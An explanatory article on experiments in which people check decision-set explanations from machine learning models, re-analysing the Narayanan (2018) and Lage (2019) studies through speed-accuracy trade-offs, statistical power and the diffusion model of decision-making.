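# Speed and accuracy when people check model explanations, and why accuracy often stays flat

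## Checking an explanation: the task, the two measures and the trade-off between them

Interpretable machine learning is the part of AI research that builds systems whose outputs come with reasons a person can follow. A model that recommends a drug, for instance, might also list the rules that led to the recommendation. Researchers run experiments to test whether people can use such explanations. Participants see the model's input, its recommendation and the explanation, and they judge whether the three agree. The researchers record how long each judgment takes and whether it is right.

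Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) ran the founding experiments of this type in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) extended them from one kind of question to three in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. In both studies, more complex explanations mostly made people slower and had much less effect on their accuracy. The usual account is that the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed and had excluded those who failed the practice questions from the analysis. Testing that account requires knowing fairly exactly what the participants were doing and how speed and accuracy depend on each other.

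### A worked question

Both teams wrote their explanations as decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules, each mapping some conditions to some outputs. They also made every question about a different alien, with its own tastes or its own illnesses, so that participants could not answer from what they already knew about food or medicine. Here is a small invented example in the same style, about what to feed one alien:

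1. coughing or sleepy → unwell
2. unwell and weekend → fruit and grains
3. snowing or grumpy → dairy or vegetables

The input is two observations, that it is the weekend and that the alien is coughing. The recommended output is mango and rice. A dictionary next to the question lists mango under fruit, rice under grains, milk under dairy and carrots under vegetables, so people don't have to work out which category each food belongs to. Their task is to decide whether the recommendation is consistent with the rules and the observations.

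A careful participant looks for the observations among the conditions. Coughing appears in line 1, where "or" joins the conditions, so coughing alone is enough for the alien to count as unwell. That doesn't settle what it should eat, so the participant continues to line 2, which requires that the alien is unwell and that it is the weekend. Both hold, so the alien should get fruit and grains. Line 3 requires snow or a grumpy alien, and the observations include neither. Finally, the participant checks the dictionary, which lists mango as a fruit and rice as a grain, so the answer is yes. If the recommendation were mango and milk, the answer would be no, because the grain is missing.

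This task is verification, which means judging whether a given output is consistent with a given input and explanation. None of the steps is hard, but a participant can read "and" as "or", give up after line 1, or misremember the dictionary. Someone who makes such a mistake may still get the question right, since there are only two possible answers.

A yes can be correct here even if the rules describe the alien badly and the mango would poison it. Narayanan and colleagues chose verification because it is the simplest of what they call intrinsic tasks, which people can do from the explanation alone. Spotting when a system is about to make a mistake, or deciding how far to trust it, also takes knowledge of the world. They call these tasks extrinsic and say they are what ultimately matters. High accuracy at verification therefore doesn't show that people would catch a model's errors in practice.

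The word "unwell" in line 1 is a cognitive chunk, a new concept defined from several input conditions. It is explicit because it has a name and its own line. An implicit version would drop line 1 and start line 2 with "(coughing or sleepy) and weekend". The logic would be the same, but the explanation would have fewer, longer lines.

### Simulation and counterfactual questions

Lage and colleagues added two other questions that use the same material. In simulation, the participant works out from the explanation what the model would output for a given input. The participant sees the same rules and observations, but without the mango and rice, and is asked what the alien should eat. They follow lines 1 and 2 as before, but now have to produce "fruit and grains" themselves and tick suitable boxes.

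A counterfactual question changes one part of the input and asks whether the answer would change. Suppose it is snowing and the alien is not coughing, while everything else stays the same. Would the alien's satisfaction with mango and rice change? Line 1 no longer applies, so line 2 fails too. Line 3 now applies and calls for dairy or vegetables. Mango and rice suited the alien before but don't now, so the correct answer is that its satisfaction changes.

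The question is about the verdict on the recommendation, not about what the rules prescribe. If the original recommendation were mango alone, it would be wrong both before the snow (no grain) and after it (no dairy or vegetables). The correct answer would be "no change", even though the prescribed meal is completely different. In effect, the participant has to check the recommendation twice and compare the results.

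### Response time and accuracy

Response time is the number of seconds from the display of a question to the submission of an answer. It includes time spent reading, searching the rules, looking things up, reconsidering and being distracted. Both teams plotted response times for correct answers only, after subtracting each participant's average so that habitually slow readers would not distort the comparison.

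Psychologists have long left wrong answers out of their analyses of reaction times. Pachella (1973), in *The Interpretation of Reaction Time in Information Processing Research*, traces this practice to the idea that a reaction time is the minimum a person needs to respond correctly, so something else seems to have happened on a trial with an error. He thought the practice solved little, because correct answers also get faster when people let their error rate rise. The remaining times therefore still depend on how careful people were.

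Accuracy is the share of questions that participants answer correctly. For verification, they must give the right yes or no, and for a counterfactual question they must correctly judge whether the verdict changes. For simulation, Lage and colleagues accepted any combination of correct categories. The score expected from guessing also differs. Both teams made half of the verification recommendations consistent and half inconsistent, so guessing would score about 50 percent. Guessing which boxes to tick in a simulation question would score much lower. An accuracy of 75 percent is therefore only halfway from guessing to a perfect score in verification, but more than halfway in simulation.

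### The trade-off as a curve

People usually make more errors on the same task when they answer faster. This relation is called the speed-accuracy trade-off. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014), a standard review, follows the idea through more than a century of experiments. Psychologists draw the trade-off as a curve of accuracy against time. Accuracy stays at chance for the first moments, when the person has nothing to go on. It then rises, quickly at first and more slowly later, until it reaches a plateau where more time doesn't improve it.

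For the share of correct answers P after t seconds, one can write the curve as

P(t) = c + (a − c) × (1 − e^(−β(t − δ))) when t is greater than δ, and P(t) = c before that.

Here c is the chance level, δ is the time when accuracy starts to rise, β is how fast it rises and a is the plateau. The exponential shape comes from the psychologist Wickelgren. Researchers often fit it to a sensitivity score that starts at zero, as in *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer*. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* instead uses a version for the probability of a correct response, with chance at 0.5 and the plateau at 1.

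In a hypothetical example, chance accuracy is 50 percent, the plateau is 95 percent, and accuracy starts to rise after 5 seconds. β is 0.1 per second for an easier explanation and 0.05 per second for a harder one.

| Seconds taken | Accuracy, easier explanation | Accuracy, harder explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 15 | 78% | 68% |
| 25 | 89% | 78% |
| 45 | 94% | 89% |
| 85 | 95% | 94% |

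Going down a column means moving along one curve, because only the time changes, as it does when a deadline is set. Going across a row means shifting to another curve, because the task gets harder while the time stays the same, as happens when rules are added to the decision set.

Results are hard to interpret when participants have no time limit, because they can stay accurate on harder explanations by taking longer. Suppose someone spends 45 seconds on the easier of two explanations and 85 on the harder one, and is 94 percent accurate on both. The added complexity increases the time by 40 seconds but doesn't change the accuracy. If the same person had to stop at 25 seconds on each of the same explanations, accuracy would be 89 percent on the easier one and 78 percent on the harder one.

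Difficulty can also affect other parts of the curve. With more lines to read, accuracy may start to rise later. A confusing rule may lower the plateau if people misread it no matter how long they look at it.

Heitz calls an average time and an average accuracy, taken under one set of instructions, only a "snapshot". If one group is slower and more accurate than another, these averages can't show whether its members were better at the task or just more careful. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to make people work at several speeds and trace the curve of accuracy against speed.

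Snapshots taken near the plateau are especially hard to interpret. Pachella points out that the curve is so flat there that a tiny difference in error rate can go with a large difference in time. In the table, accuracy on the easier explanation takes another 40 seconds to rise from 94 to 95 percent. If everybody answers everything correctly, the times mean little, because any time past the start of the plateau produces the same perfect score. A related problem is the ceiling effect, in which scores are so near the maximum that they can hardly reflect differences in difficulty.

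Psychologists worked out this curve mostly on much quicker decisions, such as pressing a key to identify a letter, with deadlines of well under a second. Checking a decision set takes several steps, and someone who stops after line 1 of the example knows that the alien is unwell but nothing about the mango. Accuracy on a single question may well rise in jumps, in which case the smooth curve would be an average over many people and questions. The broad shape, which starts at chance, climbs and then levels off, probably applies here too, but there is less reason to trust the exact formula.

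### Four things that "time pressure" can mean

Studies use the phrase "time pressure" for quite different arrangements, and these don't all push people along the curve in the same way.

The mildest way to influence the trade-off is to give participants an instruction. Both decision-set teams told participants that accuracy was the primary goal and speed the secondary one. According to Heitz, most behavioural studies simply ask for both high accuracy and fast responses, and he repeats a 1961 joke by the psychologist Edwards that a computer would reject such a problem as insoluble. Ranking the two goals is an improvement, but it doesn't tell participants how many seconds it is worth spending to avoid one mistake. Each participant has to decide that, and may decide differently for easy and hard questions.

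Payment schemes can set how much speed is worth relative to accuracy. In a scheme from 1966 that Heitz describes, Fitts gave one point for a fast correct response and took one away for a slow wrong one. To encourage speed, he also took away 0.5 points for a slow correct response and only 0.1 for a fast wrong one. To encourage accuracy, he swapped those two penalties. Online studies often reward speed without intending to. If the fee and the number of questions are fixed, participants earn more per hour by finishing sooner, as Lage and colleagues note about their own participants. The pay in their study therefore favoured speed to some extent, even though the instruction favoured accuracy.

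A visible timer is a stronger nudge, though people may be free to overrun it. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked participants to prescribe medicines to sick aliens, in most conditions with advice from an AI. Those under time pressure saw a clock that started at 60 seconds for each alien, turned orange at 10 seconds and red at zero, and then ran into negative numbers. Nothing else happened if they overran it, but a second clock ended the work when time for the whole session ran out. Participants could therefore spend 90 seconds on a hard alien and make up the time on easy ones. The study also offered a $3 bonus to the top performer in each condition.

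An enforced time limit is a deadline after which people can only guess or can't answer at all. In the human evaluation in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), for example, people had 45 seconds to judge whether each of a language model's solutions to maths problems was correct, and were told to make their best guess if they ran out of time. What happens at the deadline affects the score, because a forced guess on a yes-or-no question is right about half the time, while a missing answer may be counted as an error or left out of the data.

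Even an enforced time limit only sets a maximum, because people can answer early. Some psychologists also set a minimum by using a response signal, usually a tone. Participants have to wait for the signal and then respond within a fraction of a second.

*How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* uses Ordóñez and Benson's distinction between time constraints and time pressure. Any deadline is a time constraint, but it creates time pressure only if it causes stress and people feel they have to cope with it. A ten-minute limit on the mango question would be a constraint, but nobody would feel pressured by it. A red clock with no consequences could make people feel pressured without limiting their time.

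### Two meanings of flat accuracy

Accuracy can "stay flat" in two senses. People may make about as many errors with complex explanations as with simple ones, or they may make about as many errors with less time as with more. The two are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other.

The invented participant's accuracy was flat across difficulty, at 94 percent on both explanations, but not across time. A 25-second limit would have lowered the two scores by different amounts. Lage and colleagues likewise wrote that, under a time limit, effects on their participants' response times should turn into effects on accuracy. Accuracy can also be flat across time but not across difficulty. If accuracy with a confusing explanation plateaus at a low level, it will be the same under two generous time limits but still worse than with a clear explanation.

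The two claims require different experiments. To test whether accuracy stays flat across difficulty, researchers have to vary the explanation and keep the instructions the same. They should also report response times, because people may be keeping their accuracy steady by taking longer. To test whether accuracy stays flat across time, researchers have to keep the questions the same and assign people different amounts of time. Comparing quick and slow answers within a single untimed study is a poor substitute, because people tend to spend longer on questions they find hard, so the slow answers can contain more errors even when extra time helps.

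## The decision-set experiments of 2018 and 2019, and how flat accuracy was

Both decision-set studies tested whether accuracy stays flat as explanations get harder. In 2018, Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 people and asked them only verification questions. For the 2019 follow-up, the same six researchers and Isaac Lage recruited another 900 and asked verification, simulation and counterfactual questions. They found no clear effect of complexity on accuracy. That fairly describes the effect of adding rules, but their experiments were too small to show whether other kinds of complexity affected accuracy. The 2018 results also include at least one drop in accuracy that was probably large.

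### How the experiments worked

Both teams recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Participants answered questions about the aliens' meals in the recipe domain and about their medicines in the clinical domain. Lage and colleagues kept the logic of the questions identical in the two domains and changed only the story, to see whether the results would differ when a mistake could kill the alien rather than give it a bad meal. Each drug's name starts with the first letter of its class (the antibiotics are Aerove, Adenon and Athoxin), to make the drugs about as easy to keep track of as foods.

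In separate experiments, they varied the same three kinds of complexity that Narayanan and colleagues had studied. In the length experiment, the decision set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and the output side of each line had 2 or 5 terms ("fruit and grains" has two). In the chunk experiment, the rules contained 1, 3 or 5 cognitive chunks, either explicit or implicit, and participants needed all of them to reach the answer. In the repetition experiment, the conditions observed in the question appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in a list of six rules. The more often a condition appears, the more lines a reader may have to check before finding the one that applies.

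Lage and colleagues chose these features after pilot studies in which they also varied several others, and they report keeping the ones that affected response time. A feature that caused errors without slowing people down could therefore have been dropped before the main experiments. They also tried several layouts and picked the one with the highest accuracy and user satisfaction, which showed the conditions in blue and the outputs in orange. Choosing the layout this way is sensible if the aim is to study rules rather than bad layouts, but both choices make it more likely that complexity will show up in response times and not in errors.

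Each participant in the follow-up took part in one experiment in one domain. The length and chunk experiments had 18 questions each, six of each type. The repetition experiment had 12. Every question gave three observations, all of which participants needed to work out the answer. After answering, but before learning whether they were right, they rated how hard the explanation was to use, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). Participants earned $3 and took about 19 minutes on average, according to *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), the conference version of the same study. After exclusions, each of the six experiments had between 52 and 70 participants, 367 in all.

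Using a single handwritten decision set for each combination of levels weakens all the results. The researchers reused each set for the three question types, with the words swapped around. If the only 10-line set with 5 output terms happened to contain an easy rule, that would look like an effect of length. Their statistical tests allow for chance differences between answers but not between decision sets.

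### More complex explanations took longer

Lage and colleagues fitted a regression to the data from each experiment to estimate how much each added line, term or chunk changes the result while the other features stay the same. The table gives their estimates for response time (correct answers only) and rated difficulty.

| Change to the explanation | Seconds, clinical | Seconds, recipe | Difficulty, clinical | Difficulty, recipe |
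|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.17* | +1.01 | +0.05* | +0.05* |
| One more output term | +2.35* | +1.57 | +0.12* | +0.12* |
| One more chunk | +6.04* | +5.88* | +0.18* | +0.25* |
| Implicit instead of explicit chunks | −13.0* | −7.93* | −0.23* | −0.12 |
| One more repetition | +1.90 | +0.88 | +0.06 | +0.07 |

The stars mark effects that remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. The study involved 66 tests, and if nothing had any effect, about three of them would still fall below the usual threshold of p = 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides that threshold by the number of tests, so an effect here needs a p-value below about 0.0008.

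Chunks had by far the largest effect on time. Going from one chunk to five added about 24 seconds in both domains, which is a lot in a 19-minute session that includes the tutorial. Going from 2 lines to 10 added only 8 or 9 seconds. Readers can skip most of the extra lines after glancing at their conditions, but they have to work through any chunk the answer depends on. Each extra output term added more time than an extra line, probably because people can scan the conditions for relevant words but have to read the whole output. Repetition had no significant effect on time in either domain.

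The follow-up's text and table disagree about the length experiment. According to the text, lines and output terms significantly affected response time only in the recipe domain, but the table shows significant effects only in the clinical domain. The conference version has the same contradiction. The table is right, because its recipe column matches the numbers in a shorter workshop paper, where Lage and colleagues reported only the recipe experiments. The text also swaps the two domains in at least three other sentences, including one about which domain's participants found implicit chunks easier. The error matters little, since the two domains gave similar estimates and the recipe results missed a strict significance threshold.

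### Explicit chunks were slower than implicit ones

Lage and colleagues had expected people to be faster with explicit chunks, which have their own name and line. Instead, participants answered 13 seconds faster in the clinical domain and 8 seconds faster in the recipe domain when the chunks were implicit, meaning the rules spelled them out wherever they used them. Narayanan and colleagues had also found that people were slower with explicit chunks than with implicit ones.

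One possible reason is that people can check an implicit chunk within one long line. With an explicit chunk, they have to find the definition, decide whether it holds, remember the result and look for the rule that uses the name. Lage and colleagues also suggest that the extra lines make the explanation harder to scan. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on the interpretation* (2018), which looks at how people read machine-learned rules, links the result to fluency, the ease with which people process information. However, it says the implicit version had more lines to read, when it had fewer, longer ones.

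The result may not apply to named concepts in general. In the follow-up, each explicit chunk appeared only twice after its definition, so naming it saved little reading. A concept that came up in twenty rules, or one the reader already knew, might well be worth defining. Lage and colleagues recommend testing both possibilities.

People may also have been a little less careful with implicit chunks. Their accuracy was about 3 to 5 percentage points lower with them in both domains of the follow-up, though neither difference was significant, even without the correction. If people were trading some accuracy for speed, we would expect faster and less accurate answers, so the time saving may overstate how much easier implicit chunks are.

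The difficulty ratings mostly followed the response times. Four extra chunks raised the rating by 0.7 points in the clinical domain and by one point in the recipe domain, while eight extra lines raised it by about 0.4 points. People therefore noticed the added complexity. Lage and colleagues caution that the ratings may partly reflect the pay, which favoured quick answers.

### Accuracy in 2018 was not entirely flat

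Narayanan and colleagues tested how five features affected accuracy: the number of lines, output terms, chunks and repetitions, and whether the chunks were implicit. Testing them in two domains gave ten accuracy coefficients. Including the tests for time and satisfaction, they ran 30 tests, so the corrected significance threshold is about 0.0017. Two of the ten accuracy coefficients appear to meet it, both in the clinical domain, where accuracy fell with more lines and rose with more chunks.

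How much accuracy fell depends on what the coefficients mean. Narayanan and colleagues write that they used logistic regression, in which a coefficient is a change in the log-odds of a correct answer. (The odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm.) On that reading, going from 2 lines to 10 would lower accuracy by only about 2 or 3 percentage points.

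The p-values in the 2018 results don't fit a logistic regression. A coefficient and its p-value together determine the standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. With the same data, the standard error from a logistic regression is about 1/(p(1 − p)) times the one from a linear regression, where p is the average accuracy. At 75 percent accuracy, it is more than five times as large. The standard errors implied by the 2018 results are the size a linear regression would give at an average accuracy of roughly 69 to 81 percent. A logistic regression on the same number of answers couldn't produce standard errors that small at any level of accuracy.

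If the coefficients are linear, going from 2 lines to 10 lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points in the clinical domain and about 9 in the recipe domain, although the recipe effect did not pass the corrected threshold. These figures are inferred from the published coefficients and p-values, and they conflict with the stated method. If they are right, the loss was serious. Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy in verification, so someone who falls from 80 to 66 percent has lost almost half of their advantage over guessing.

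The positive effect of chunks is harder to believe. More concepts might make people concentrate, but the effect could also come from the particular rules the researchers wrote. In the follow-up, the estimated effect of chunks on accuracy was slightly negative in both domains, so the 2018 result is probably not a good basis for a theory.

### Accuracy in the follow-up depended mostly on the question

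In the follow-up, none of the ten complexity coefficients for accuracy was significant after correction. Here the coefficients do behave like logistic ones, so for a given number of answers, their standard errors depend on how often people were right. Lage and colleagues plotted the accuracies but didn't print the numbers, so the averages below are estimated from the standard errors. They reproduce the published standard errors closely and are probably within a couple of points of the true values.

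| Experiment | Simulation | Verification | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, clinical | 88% | 95% | 65% |
| Length, recipe | 94% | 96% | 74% |
| Chunks, clinical | 73% | 84% | 65% |
| Chunks, recipe | 80% | 87% | 65% |
| Repetition, clinical | 84% | 86% | 64% |
| Repetition, recipe | 80% | 83% | 67% |

Counterfactual questions were the hardest in all six experiments, and the difference from simulation was significant in all but the clinical chunk experiment. In the recipe length experiment, the coefficient was −1.70, so the odds of a correct answer were less than a fifth of those for simulation. That would lower an accuracy of 94 percent (odds of about 15 to 1) to about 74 percent (odds of about 2.8 to 1).

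Even these low scores overstate how often participants worked out the answer, because a counterfactual question has only two possible answers. If everyone either worked out the answer correctly or guessed, an accuracy of 65 percent would mean that people had worked out only 30 percent of the answers and guessed the other 70 percent, getting half of those right. What people did was surely more complicated. Some may have consistently misunderstood the question, for instance by reporting whether the prescribed meal changed rather than whether the verdict on the recommendation did.

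Guessing may also explain why people scored higher on verification than on simulation, even though verification seems to require simulating the model first and then comparing. If 88 percent of people can work out what the alien should eat and the rest guess yes or no, 94 percent will get the verification question right. In the clinical length experiment, people scored about 88 percent on simulation and 95 percent on verification. Guessing fits the repetition experiments less well, because verification scores were only 2 or 3 points higher there.

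Participants also spent between 9 and 21 seconds longer on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions. They had been told to put accuracy first, but even with the extra time they got many more of these hardest questions wrong. Their accuracy was roughly flat across explanations but differed clearly between types of question.

### Ceiling effects

A ceiling effect can make accuracy look flat even when the explanations differ in difficulty. Suppose the harder of two explanations lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.5. Someone who was right 96 percent of the time will fall to 94 percent, a loss that a small study will miss, while someone who started at 70 percent will fall to 59 percent.

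In the follow-up's length experiments, people scored 95 and 96 percent on verification, and 94 percent on simulation in the recipe domain. These scores left hardly any room for short explanations to produce higher accuracy than long ones.

Accuracy was not near the ceiling in the rest of the follow-up. In the chunk experiments, average accuracy ranged from 65 percent for counterfactual questions to 87 percent for verification in the recipe domain. Accuracy on counterfactual questions was well below the ceiling everywhere, so if it stayed flat, the ceiling was not the cause. The implied averages in the 2018 study, 69 to 81 percent, were also well below the ceiling, and accuracy seems to have fallen with length.

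### How large a drop could the follow-up have missed?

"Not significant" can mean that an effect is absent or that the study was too small to find it. In the recipe length experiment, 59 people answered six questions at each length (two output sizes times three question types), which makes 354 answers per length. At about 90 percent accuracy, the standard error of the difference between two lengths is

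√(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 354) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 percentage points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the ordinary 0.05 threshold, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is some 6 points. The corrected threshold of 0.0008 raises that to between 9 and 10 points. A drop of 5 points, meaning half as many errors again, would have gone unnoticed almost half the time under the ordinary threshold and about nine times in ten under the corrected one.

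The correction protects researchers from mistaking chance results for real effects, which is what Lage and colleagues wanted when they looked for types of complexity that matter. But the stricter threshold also makes it more likely that they find no significant effects, so it doesn't protect against wrongly concluding that accuracy is flat.

Confidence intervals are more informative because they show which effect sizes are compatible with the data. The next table converts the published coefficients into approximate changes in accuracy, averaged over the three question types. The brackets contain 95 percent intervals, not corrected for multiple tests.

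| Change to the explanation | Clinical, percentage points | Recipe, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 10 lines | +3 (−2 to +8) | 0 (−4 to +5) |
| From 2 to 5 output terms | −5 (−9 to −1) | −3 (−7 to 0) |
| From 1 to 5 chunks | −3 (−9 to +4) | −2 (−8 to +3) |
| From explicit to implicit chunks | −5 (−10 to +1) | −3 (−8 to +2) |
| From 2 to 5 repetitions | +1 (−7 to +10) | −2 (−10 to +5) |

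The evidence that accuracy stayed flat is strongest for the number of lines. Making the decision set five times as long probably lowered accuracy by no more than 4 points in the recipe domain and 2 in the clinical domain. For chunks and repetitions, the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a loss of 7 to 10 points. Chunks had a large effect on time, but the experiments were too imprecise to show whether they also affected accuracy.

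In the follow-up, the number of output terms is the most likely exception to flat accuracy. Accuracy fell by a few points in both domains as outputs got longer, with p-values of 0.011 and 0.077. Neither meets the corrected threshold. The two domains had different participants, so their estimates can be combined, giving a p-value of about 0.002. That still misses the threshold, and singling out the most suspicious result after seeing them all exaggerates the evidence. Even so, it seems more likely than not that longer outputs caused some extra errors, since people have to read outputs in full and a longer one gives them more chances to make a mistake.

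This doesn't fully agree with the 2018 study, in which more lines appeared to reduce accuracy and the number of output terms had no significant effect. The results for the number of lines may differ because the 2018 study tested only verification, and verification accuracy was close to the ceiling in the follow-up's length experiments. A drop of 14 points at around 75 percent accuracy is a change of about 0.75 in the log-odds. At around 95 percent, the same change in log-odds would lower accuracy by only about 4 points. Averaging over three question types would shrink that drop to little more than 1 point if the other two were unaffected, which is too small for the follow-up to have detected.

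This explanation only works if length makes verification harder without making simulation and counterfactual questions harder, which would be odd because all three start with finding the rule that applies. Accuracy was lower on counterfactual questions, so an equal loss there would have been easy to see. Alternatively, the 2018 drop may have come partly from the particular rules in the longer decision sets, but the two studies don't contain enough different decision sets to tell.

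### Related studies since then

Later researchers have sometimes described these findings as stronger than they were. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021), a paper on how to display rules on a screen, cites Lage and colleagues as finding that rule complexity can influence response time, accuracy and confidence. The effect on response time is well supported. But Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of complexity on accuracy, and their participants rated difficulty, not confidence in their answers.

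*An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021) compared visual layouts for rules, using 338 paid participants recruited through Prolific. The researchers registered their predictions in advance. They expected people to be substantially slower when the layout did not line up the features across rules, but expected no substantial difference in accuracy, because they had designed the tasks to measure efficiency more than correctness. The experiment varied the layout instead of the complexity of the rules, so it isn't a replication of the decision-set studies, but the prediction shows how much flat accuracy can depend on a study's design. Researchers who choose questions that most people can answer, and let them take their time, should expect most of the differences to appear in response times.

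Accuracy did depend on complexity in an experiment with a different kind of model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) had people simulate a model that predicts housing prices. They varied how many features the model used and whether people could see its workings. Participants simulated it best when they could see its workings and it used few features. Small mistakes show up in a price estimate but not in a yes-or-no answer, which may partly explain the different result, though the models and tasks also differ in other ways.

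## Why people told to put accuracy first slow down instead of making more errors

Both teams that studied decision sets thought their instructions to participants explained why accuracy changed so little. Narayanan and colleagues reasoned that people who try to go as fast as they can without making mistakes will take longer on a harder question rather than get it wrong. They also credited the practice filter. Lage and colleagues credited only the instruction, which they described as "effectively pushing any effects into response time".

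This sounds almost too obvious to need checking, but it can't be quite right as it stands. People who really made no mistakes would have been 100 percent accurate, and average accuracy in the follow-up ranged from about 64 to 96 percent. The explanation needs a weaker claim, that people accept some risk of error and accept the same risk on every question. Written out in full, it has four assumptions:

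1. People aim for the same accuracy on every question.
2. They notice when a question is hard.
3. They can become more accurate on it by taking more time.
4. Nothing stops them from taking that time.

If all four are true, people keep working on a hard question until their risk of error is as low as on an easy one, so accuracy stays flat across difficulty levels.

### How well the assumptions hold up

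Neither team set a deadline in the main experiments, so people were free to take their time, but doing so cost them money. Participants in the follow-up earned a fixed $3 for about 19 minutes, or roughly a quarter of a cent per second, so the 24 seconds that four extra chunks added to a question were worth about six cents. They took the extra time anyway, though some may have stopped sooner than they would have liked. To test whether the fixed fee lowered accuracy on the hardest questions, researchers could pay people by the hour and see if accuracy rises.

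Having more time also improves accuracy, at least up to a point. Both papers describe pilot studies in which accuracy was much lower when the researchers asked people to respond quickly or gave them a time limit. So people lose accuracy when they have less time than they want, but they may not gain any by taking more. Someone who reads "or" as "and" will probably do so again on a second reading. Researchers could test this by making participants wait a minute before they can submit an answer. If accuracy on hard questions didn't improve, that would mean people already take as much time as helps them.

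It is harder to tell whether people notice difficulty while working. Participants rated complex explanations as harder, but only after answering, so they may have been judging by how long they had just spent. But anyone can see at a glance that ten rules are more than two. When people overlook a difficulty, they make more errors without slowing down. Implicit chunks may be an example, since people answered faster with them but may have made slightly more errors. Such cases are probably rare here, because the researchers kept the features that had slowed people down in the pilots.

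The counterfactual questions are the biggest problem for the idea that people aim for the same accuracy everywhere. In all six experiments of the follow-up, participants rated these questions 0.3 to 1 point harder than simulation questions on the five-point scale. They also spent longer on them, so they apparently noticed the difficulty and used their freedom to slow down, but they still made many more errors. Either they settled for lower accuracy or more time didn't help.

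People may aim to feel sure rather than to be right. A participant who has misunderstood a counterfactual question can still feel sure of a wrong answer. If people do aim to feel sure, accuracy stays flat only if their confidence is equally reliable for simple and complex explanations, which is a strong assumption. Neither team asked participants how confident they were, so the results don't show whether people work this way.

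### The diffusion model

To work out how much extra time a harder question should take, we need a model of how people decide. Psychologists often use the diffusion model for quick choices between two answers. In this model, a person collects evidence bit by bit in a running total that starts at zero. Evidence for the correct answer raises the total, and evidence for the wrong answer lowers it. The person gives the correct answer if the total reaches an upper boundary, a, and the wrong answer if it reaches a lower boundary, −a.

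The drift, v, is the average amount by which the total rises per second, and it is lower on harder questions. The total also moves up and down at random, which is why people sometimes end up at the wrong boundary. The height of the boundary is how much evidence a person requires before answering, so cautious people have a higher a. Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy*, give simple formulas for a version with equally distant boundaries. If we measure evidence in units that give the random movement a variance of 1 per second, they become

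accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. In this model, tanh(av) equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so it is 0 for someone guessing and close to 1 for someone almost always right. Palmer and colleagues add a constant to the decision time to account for the time it takes to see the display and make the response.

Accuracy depends only on the boundary a times the drift v. If a question gets harder and v halves, people have to double a to stay equally accurate. Mean decision time then quadruples, because a/v is four times as large. For example, someone who is 95 percent accurate on an easy question and takes 10 seconds on average has a drift of about 0.36 and a boundary of about 4.0. The table shows what happens when that drift halves.

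| Question | Boundary | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 4.0 | 95% | 10 seconds |
| Harder, boundary unchanged | 4.0 | 81% | 14 seconds |
| Harder, boundary doubled | 8.1 | 95% | 40 seconds |

The middle row is a problem for the usual account. The person in that row follows the accuracy-first instruction by setting a cautious boundary and keeping it fixed. On the harder question, they slow down a little and make nearly four times as many errors. So the instruction alone doesn't produce flat accuracy. People also have to raise the boundary by the right amount on harder questions.

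A fixed boundary also limits how much people can slow down. As the drift approaches zero, the mean decision time approaches a², which is about 16 seconds in this example, and by then the person is guessing. The limit is tighter when people start out less accurate. Someone who is right 87 percent of the time on easy questions will take at most 28 percent longer on average on harder ones.

The slowdown in the follow-up's chunk experiments was probably larger than that. People answered 18 questions in a session of about 19 minutes, so they can't have averaged much more than a minute per question. Four extra chunks added 24 seconds, so they must have increased the time by roughly half, if not more. If the diffusion model applies, people raised the boundary when there were more chunks. Otherwise, the extra seconds went into something other than weighing evidence, such as finding and reading definitions.

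### What people do when told to be accurate

There is good evidence that people raise the boundary when an experimenter asks for accuracy. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, had 14 students judge whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right. They made the task harder by having fewer of the dots move together. Before each block of 96 trials, they told the students to respond either as quickly or as accurately as possible. In the model fitted to the results, the two boundaries were 39 percent farther apart under the accuracy instruction. Median response times rose by 120 to 200 milliseconds, a lot for decisions that take about half a second, while accuracy rose by at most 6 percentage points.

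But the students don't seem to have raised the boundary further for harder displays. Under each instruction, the model fitted the results well with a single boundary for all four levels of difficulty. The fitted values put accuracy under the accuracy instruction at roughly 60 percent on the hardest displays and over 90 percent on the easiest. In another experiment, Ratcliff and McKoon asked 15 students to be both fast and accurate, much as the decision-set teams did. Accuracy fell from 94 percent on the easiest displays to 58 percent on the hardest, while the mean response time rose only from about 550 to 660 milliseconds, which is the pattern in the middle row of the table.

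So accuracy can vary a lot even when people are told to be accurate. An important difference between the dots and decision sets is that the students couldn't know how hard a display was until they had watched it for a while, and by then they had usually answered. Someone looking at a decision set can see that it is long before starting to read, and has many seconds to decide to be more careful.

More recent work suggests that the boundary is not the only thing that changes. In *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* (Rafiei and Rahnev, 2021), 20 people judged the tilt of a striped patch shown for 33 milliseconds. Each person did 5,000 trials, with five levels of difficulty and five levels of speed pressure. The researchers varied the speed pressure by changing the penalty for slow responses. A model in which speed pressure affected only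 the boundary did not reproduce several patterns in the response times.

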